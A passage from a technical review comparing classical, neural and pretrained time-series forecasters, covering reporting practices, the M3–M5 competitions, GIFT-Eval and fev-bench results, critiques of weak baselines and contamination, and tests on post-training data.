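- **The data.** Give the version, the exact dates of each part, the number of test targets for each model, any missing periods, and known changes in how the figures were collected. For several series, say how the code orders them before it splits the data or builds windows.
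- **What each model knew.** For every input, give the last period it includes relative to the target. For every model, give the forecast origins and horizons, and say whether it was updated or refitted during the test.
- **Baselines.** Include the naive forecast, the seasonal naive forecast if there is a season, and a linear regression on the network's own inputs. For low counts, add a count regression.
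- **Scores.** Say which summary of the future each model forecasts and whether the scores pool the series or average over them. Give the mean and variance of the test outcomes, because with those two numbers a reader can check much of the rest.
- **Runs and variants.** Report the mean and standard deviation over at least several seeds, the number of settings tried for each model, and which data decided between them.
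- **Uncertainty.** Give an interval for the average loss difference that allows for autocorrelation, and show the difference for each year or quarter as well as for the whole window.
- **A second look.** Repeat the comparison from other origins. If that costs too much, limit the conclusion to the dates tested.

Code belongs on the list too, but a plain file of forecasts may be even more useful. It needs one row for each forecast, with the date, series, model, forecast and outcome. For the six models in the terrorism study, the file would have about 26,000 rows. A reader could use it to add the missing last-value forecast, confirm the test dates and plot the weekly loss differences without training any networks.

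## What larger comparisons of neural and classical models have found

The first study above used twelve series and the second used one. Comparisons over thousands of series depend much less on a single lucky window. Classical methods mostly did better in these larger comparisons until about 2018. Neural models have since caught up and are clearly ahead on some kinds of data, but the size of their lead depends heavily on how good the classical baseline is.

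### From M3 to the long-horizon benchmarks

In 2018, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared eight classical methods with ten machine-learning methods, including an LSTM, on 1,045 monthly series from M3, a public forecasting competition that Makridakis organised. They trained each model on one series at a time and forecast the last 18 months of that series. The classical methods were more accurate at every horizon, but each series had only about a hundred values, which is very little data for training a network. In 2023, Makridakis and colleagues used the M3 data again, this time training each network on many series together. Combinations of these networks beat most classical methods, especially at long horizons, but took far longer to run.

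In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast the withheld final values of 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and an LSTM trained across series. The runner-up, FFORMA, averages classical forecasts using weights that a tree-based model learns from the features of many series. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods.

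In the 2020 M5 competition, 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales for 30,490 series and their totals. The winner averaged several tree-based models trained on multiple series, and its error was 22% lower than that of the best benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing. An average of 43 neural networks came third. Only 7.5% of teams beat the benchmark. Entrants could use prices and a calendar of events, which the benchmark ignored, so part of the winner's 22% advantage probably came from this extra information.

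*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared leading transformers with DLinear and two even simpler linear models on nine datasets, at horizons mostly between 96 and 720 steps. The linear models had lower errors in nearly every case. On exchange rates, shuffling the order of the input values hardly changed the transformers' errors, which suggests that they made little use of the order. PatchTST, a transformer that takes in short blocks of consecutive values, soon had lower reported errors than DLinear on most of the same data. Neither result is secure, because Brigato and colleagues showed that slight changes in the setup can change which model leads on such benchmarks.

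Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto object to the benchmarks themselves. They trace the fixed horizons to the paper that introduced Informer, an early transformer for long forecasts, and argue that researchers now develop models to suit a handful of datasets and treat a reduction of 0.003 in mean squared error as progress. They propose also checking whether forecasts preserve trend and seasonality, and whether they help someone make a decision. The second check is more useful, because a forecast can preserve a smooth trend by missing an abrupt change that its user needed to know about.

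### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

Researchers now compare pretrained forecasters mainly on two public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built GIFT-Eval from 23 datasets with more than 144,000 series in seven domains. Combining the datasets with different frequencies and with short, medium and long horizons gives 97 configurations. Each configuration has 1 to 20 test windows, taken from roughly the last tenth of the data. Shchur and colleagues built fev-bench from 100 tasks, 46 of them with covariates, and also scored each task on up to 20 windows.

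Both benchmarks divide a model's error on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's error, then take the geometric mean of these ratios:

overall ratio = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Under the geometric mean, a model that halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another gets an overall ratio of 1, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 1.25. The skill score on fev-bench is one minus the overall ratio. fev-bench computes uncertainty intervals by resampling the tasks and recalculating the scores. These intervals show how much the standings depend on the choice of tasks, but they don't account for the choice of test dates within each task.

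Google Research's *TimesFM-3*, published on 31 August 2026, reported that its model "significantly" outperforms other forecasters on the major benchmarks. In September, The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) also ranked TimesFM-3 first on both benchmarks, ahead of the company's own model. CRPS in the table is the continuous version of the ranked probability score.

| Pretrained forecaster | GIFT-Eval, MASE ratio | GIFT-Eval, CRPS ratio | fev-bench, skill |
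|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (Google) | 0.667 | 0.456 | 48.7% |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM (IBM) | 0.685 | 0.467 | not listed |
| t0-beta (The Forecasting Company) | 0.687 | 0.474 | 46.7% |
| Toto-2.0, largest version (Datadog) | 0.696 | 0.476 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 (NXAI) | 0.697 | 0.478 | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | not listed | not listed | 47.3% |

TimesFM-3 is only two points ahead of t0-beta on fev-bench, but its lead is consistent, with lower error on 75 of the 100 tasks. Chronos-2 beats t0-beta on 57 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the 95% interval for that count would run from about 47 to 67, so it is hard to tell which of the two is more accurate.

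The rankings have already changed again. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that the company's 209-million-parameter model ranks first among pretrained models on both benchmarks and on a third, TIME. The developer slabb (2026), in *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE*, puts the lead at 0.003, less than half a per cent of the scores above. First place also depends on which models are eligible. Earlier in 2026, IBM Research announced that two of its models led GIFT-Eval. One ranked first for point forecasts among replicable models that need no training on the test dataset and have no data leakage. The other ranked first for probabilistic forecasts among replicable models without leakage or AI agents.

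### Against a well-built classical ensemble

The table leaves out classical methods, and the seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat. *Foundation or Formula?* makes a harder comparison on 1,000 monthly M4 series, most with long histories. It scores forecasts for the official 18-month test period with M4's measure, which divides a model's sMAPE and MASE by those of a naive forecast that allows for seasonality, then averages the two ratios. Theta, in the last row, is a simple classical method that won M3.

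| Forecaster | M4 measure | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA, M4 runner-up | 0.831 | 0.889 |
| Smyl's hybrid, M4 winner | 0.848 | 0.907 |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 0.939 |
| Theta | 0.926 | 1.006 |

The seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 1.306 on these series. A developer could truthfully report that TimesFM-3 reduces that error by 29%, but the average of three classical methods reduces it by the same amount. In a rank-based test, that average, TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and TiRex are each statistically indistinguishable from the best entry. The M4 entrants made their forecasts before they could see the outcomes, whereas the pretrained models appeared years after the outcomes were public. The pretrained models didn't win even though any contamination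 would have favoured them.

The best of these forecasters, FFORMA, is an ensemble of classical models, with weights set by machine learning across thousands of series. It took a specialist team to build, but TimesFM-3 nearly matched it without any fitting.

### What users gain from pretraining

An organisation with thousands of varied series may care more about avoiding bad failures than about having the lowest error on any one kind. The Forecasting Company's t0-beta outperformed the seasonal naive forecast on all 100 fev-bench tasks. *Foundation or Formula?* tested for failures directly, using 7,200 simulated series that could not have been in any model's training data. The series came from nine processes, including seasonal patterns, level shifts and sparse demand, and each had 24 to 200 values.

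For each combination of process and length, the study divided each method's average error over 12 steps by the best method's. TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.31, compared with 2.22 for automatic ARIMA, 3.00 for the average of three classical methods and 4.69 for Theta. In 180 tests against the seasonal naive forecast, Theta, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and the three-method average, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 113 and significantly worse in 19, and only ARIMA came close to matching it.

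Only TimesFM-3 was this reliable. The four other pretrained models had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, about the same as ARIMA's or worse. ARIMA's worst case came from monthly series with only two years of data, on which the software never chose a seasonal model. Repeating last year's values worked best on those series, and an analyst who plotted them might well have done that. Without the two-year seasonal series, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62.

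### Hyndman's and Bergmeir's objections

Hyndman accepts that pretrained forecasters have changed how organisations produce forecasts, but does not think they have been shown to improve accuracy in general. The main support for this view is Bergmeir's 2024 paper *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped*. According to Hyndman, Bergmeir checked the published results and found that the models often performed nowhere near as well as claimed. Besides the poorly tuned baselines mentioned earlier, some papers had chosen their statistical benchmarks selectively or left them out. Bergmeir had made a similar complaint about forecast evaluation in the machine-learning literature in *Common Pitfalls and Better Practices in Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2023).

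*Foundation or Formula?* shows how a baseline can fail unnoticed. On simulated seasonal series of 96 months, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 2.41 in one popular software package and 1.04 in another, because the first package's optimiser had settled on a poor value for one smoothing parameter. TimesFM-3, a pretrained model, scored 1.12. An analyst using the first package would report that TimesFM-3 cut the error by more than half, while one using the second would find it 8% worse.

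Weak baselines also appear in developers' reports. The Forecasting Company reports that t0-beta's error on Texas electricity prices was 39% lower than the error from repeating the latest complete day. But t0-beta received 21 covariates, including weather and power-plant outages. The comparison shows that the whole system is useful, but a regression with the same covariates might have achieved much of the gain.

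Hyndman's other main objection is contamination, for which he cites the audit by Meyer and colleagues. It is still uncertain how much contamination inflates the scores. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* measured the benefit by adding copies of test series to a model's training data, and reports a small effect that may not apply in other settings. Hyndman also warns that an average over many domains can hide poor results on the kind of series a particular business has.

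These objections justify distrusting many published margins, but they don't show that the newest models are no better than classical ones. Bergmeir's paper came out before Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, and Hyndman's article reports no new experiment. Hyndman's concern about running costs also applies less to the smaller models. Mistral reports that its largest version takes 0.14 seconds on an ordinary server processor to forecast one day from three weeks of 15-minute data. Licences can be a bigger obstacle, since Google's terms for the TimesFM-3 weights don't allow commercial use.

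### Results on later data

Testing a model on data recorded after its training removes one form of contamination. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* compared 13 forecasters on data from January 2026 onwards. The table shows the lowest MASE within each family.

| Data | Classical | Network trained on that dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
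| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

The paper reports five wins for pretrained models, one for Theta on electricity, and no detectable difference among the methods on exchange rates. It did not include an average of classical methods. Its classical models for weekly page views did not model yearly seasonality, which may explain part of the largest gap. The paper states that every model predates 2026. TimesFM-3 does not, but the previous version did nearly as well on page views.

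A bigger weakness is that every forecast starts on 1 January 2026. The hourly forecasts, including those for weather and air quality, cover only two days, one of them a public holiday, so Theta's win on electricity comes from 46 series over those two days. Several hundred series can't make up for such a short period if they share the same weather.

*Foundation or Formula?* covers 101 monthly US economic series over a longer recent period, from January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical average at 0.556, while TimesFM-3 had 0.607. None of these differences was significant. TimesFM-3's higher error came mainly from a few series where it extended a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

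*LiveHouse-TS* collects forecasts before the outcomes occur, whereas both of those tests produced theirs after the outcomes were known. Its results for June 2026 cover eight pretrained and four classical models on ten datasets, including weather, river flow and financial prices. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better, for some of the twelve models.

| Forecaster | Rank on RMSE | Rank on CRPS |
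|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

On point forecasts, seven of the eight pretrained models ranked above ARIMA, the highest-ranked classical method. This is good evidence that the pretrained models' advantage over simple baselines isn't due only to contamination, though one month is a short test and the platform had no classical ensemble.

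The CRPS ranking is harder to believe. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 do well on CRPS in older benchmarks but poorly here, which the paper attributes mainly to changing data. Another possible explanation is that the platform stored only point forecasts from these two models and TiRex. It scores a point forecast as a distribution with all its probability on that number. When outcomes follow a bell curve, this raises the expected CRPS by about 41% over that of the correct distribution, even if the point forecast is the true median. A penalty of that size would put the three models near the classical methods on CRPS, which is where they rank. In the weekly CRPS rankings for July, the same three models were among those taking turns in first place. A change in either the stored forecasts or the data could explain such a rapid recovery, so only the stored forecasts can show which explanation is right.

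The live platforms described earlier, *TS-Arena* and *Impermanent* (2026), are narrower, since each covers a single field.

### Simple patterns that pretrained models miss

A model with a high average score can still fail on easy series. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 artificial processes, including straight lines, waves and exponential growth. The models handled many of these well but underestimated growth on the exponential ones. Lower forecasts may be sensible for real data, where exponential growth usually ends, but they are wrong when the growth continues.

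The models also received a perfect leading indicator, a second series that showed the target's values in advance. On random walks, this reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the naive forecast, although copying the indicator would have given near-perfect forecasts.

The same weakness appeared in a test on the Delaware River, where water levels at an upstream gauge lead those downstream by about 14 hours. Adding the upstream readings cut DLinear's MASE by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69, but Chronos-2's by only 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. DLinear had 840 parameters in this test and was trained on the river data, while Chronos-2 was not. With the upstream readings, the two were almost equally accurate, so the test mainly shows how little Chronos-2 gained from them.

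Further training on leading indicators improved Chronos-2's use of them, so its architecture doesn't prevent it from using them. Training on all 28 processes together brought only marginal gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, but acknowledge that longer training might help. The result is consistent with Chronos-2's gains from covariates on fev-bench, where some tasks supply future values such as planned promotions. With a leading indicator, the model receives only past values and has to infer the delay.

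### When each family tends to win

| Situation | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly series cut to two years of history | Pretrained models ahead: MASE of 1.046 for TimesFM-3, 1.096 for the classical average | *Foundation or Formula?* |
| At least four years of monthly data with a drifting seasonal pattern | ARIMA's error 21–24% below TimesFM-3's | same, simulated |
| Forecasts 25 to 48 steps ahead | ARIMA has the smaller worst ratio, 1.41 against 1.80 | same, simulated |
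| Bursty series of a kind common in pretraining data | Pretrained models clearly ahead | *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* |
| Exchange rates | No method detectably better than the seasonal naive forecast | same |
| A leading indicator specific to the problem | A small trained model gains more from it | Ghoroghchian and colleagues |

The long-horizon row excludes series whose growth levels off, on which the pretrained models did even worse. On simulated series that had settled at about 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps.

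For sparse counts, the choice of metric determines which method appears best. In the simulated demand series, about 70% of the values were zero. TimesFM-3 beat every specialised method for sparse demand on MASE, but always forecasting zero did even better. When the study used the mean of TimesFM-3's predicted quantiles instead of the median, the model's squared error was about the same as that of the historical average. Its predicted distributions were slightly worse than the frequencies of past values. The simulated periods were independent, so there was no further pattern to learn from past values. If the branch office's weeks are also independent, a tally of past counts would forecast them about as well as a model with 330 million parameters.

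More history can also change which method does best on the same series. In slabb's informal test on Paris weather, Timestral lost to repeating yesterday's values with one summer of data, but beat every baseline by about a third with three years.

For some series, the choice of model hardly matters. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026), from the US Office of Financial Research, shows forecasts from ARIMA, Theta and two neural-era models, NLinear and N-BEATS. The four models' forecasts of banks' cash holdings are close to each other and to the outcomes, but their forecasts of the price gap between Treasury bonds and their futures diverge widely.

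Nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict from a series' features which model will forecast it best. *Foundation or Formula?* tried to predict TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA on each M4 series from the ten most similar simulated series, but the correlation with the actual advantage was only 0.06. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, neither seasonal strength nor a measure of predictability explained the results. Prior training on the same kind of data explained more. TimesFM trained heavily on Wikipedia page views, and its two versions outranked the Chronos models by 0.53 places on page views but by only 0.09 on other data.

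Hyndman therefore advises organisations to run a rolling-origin evaluation on their own data instead of relying on a leaderboard. Pretrained forecasters are easy to include in that test because the analyst can forecast from every origin without refitting them.
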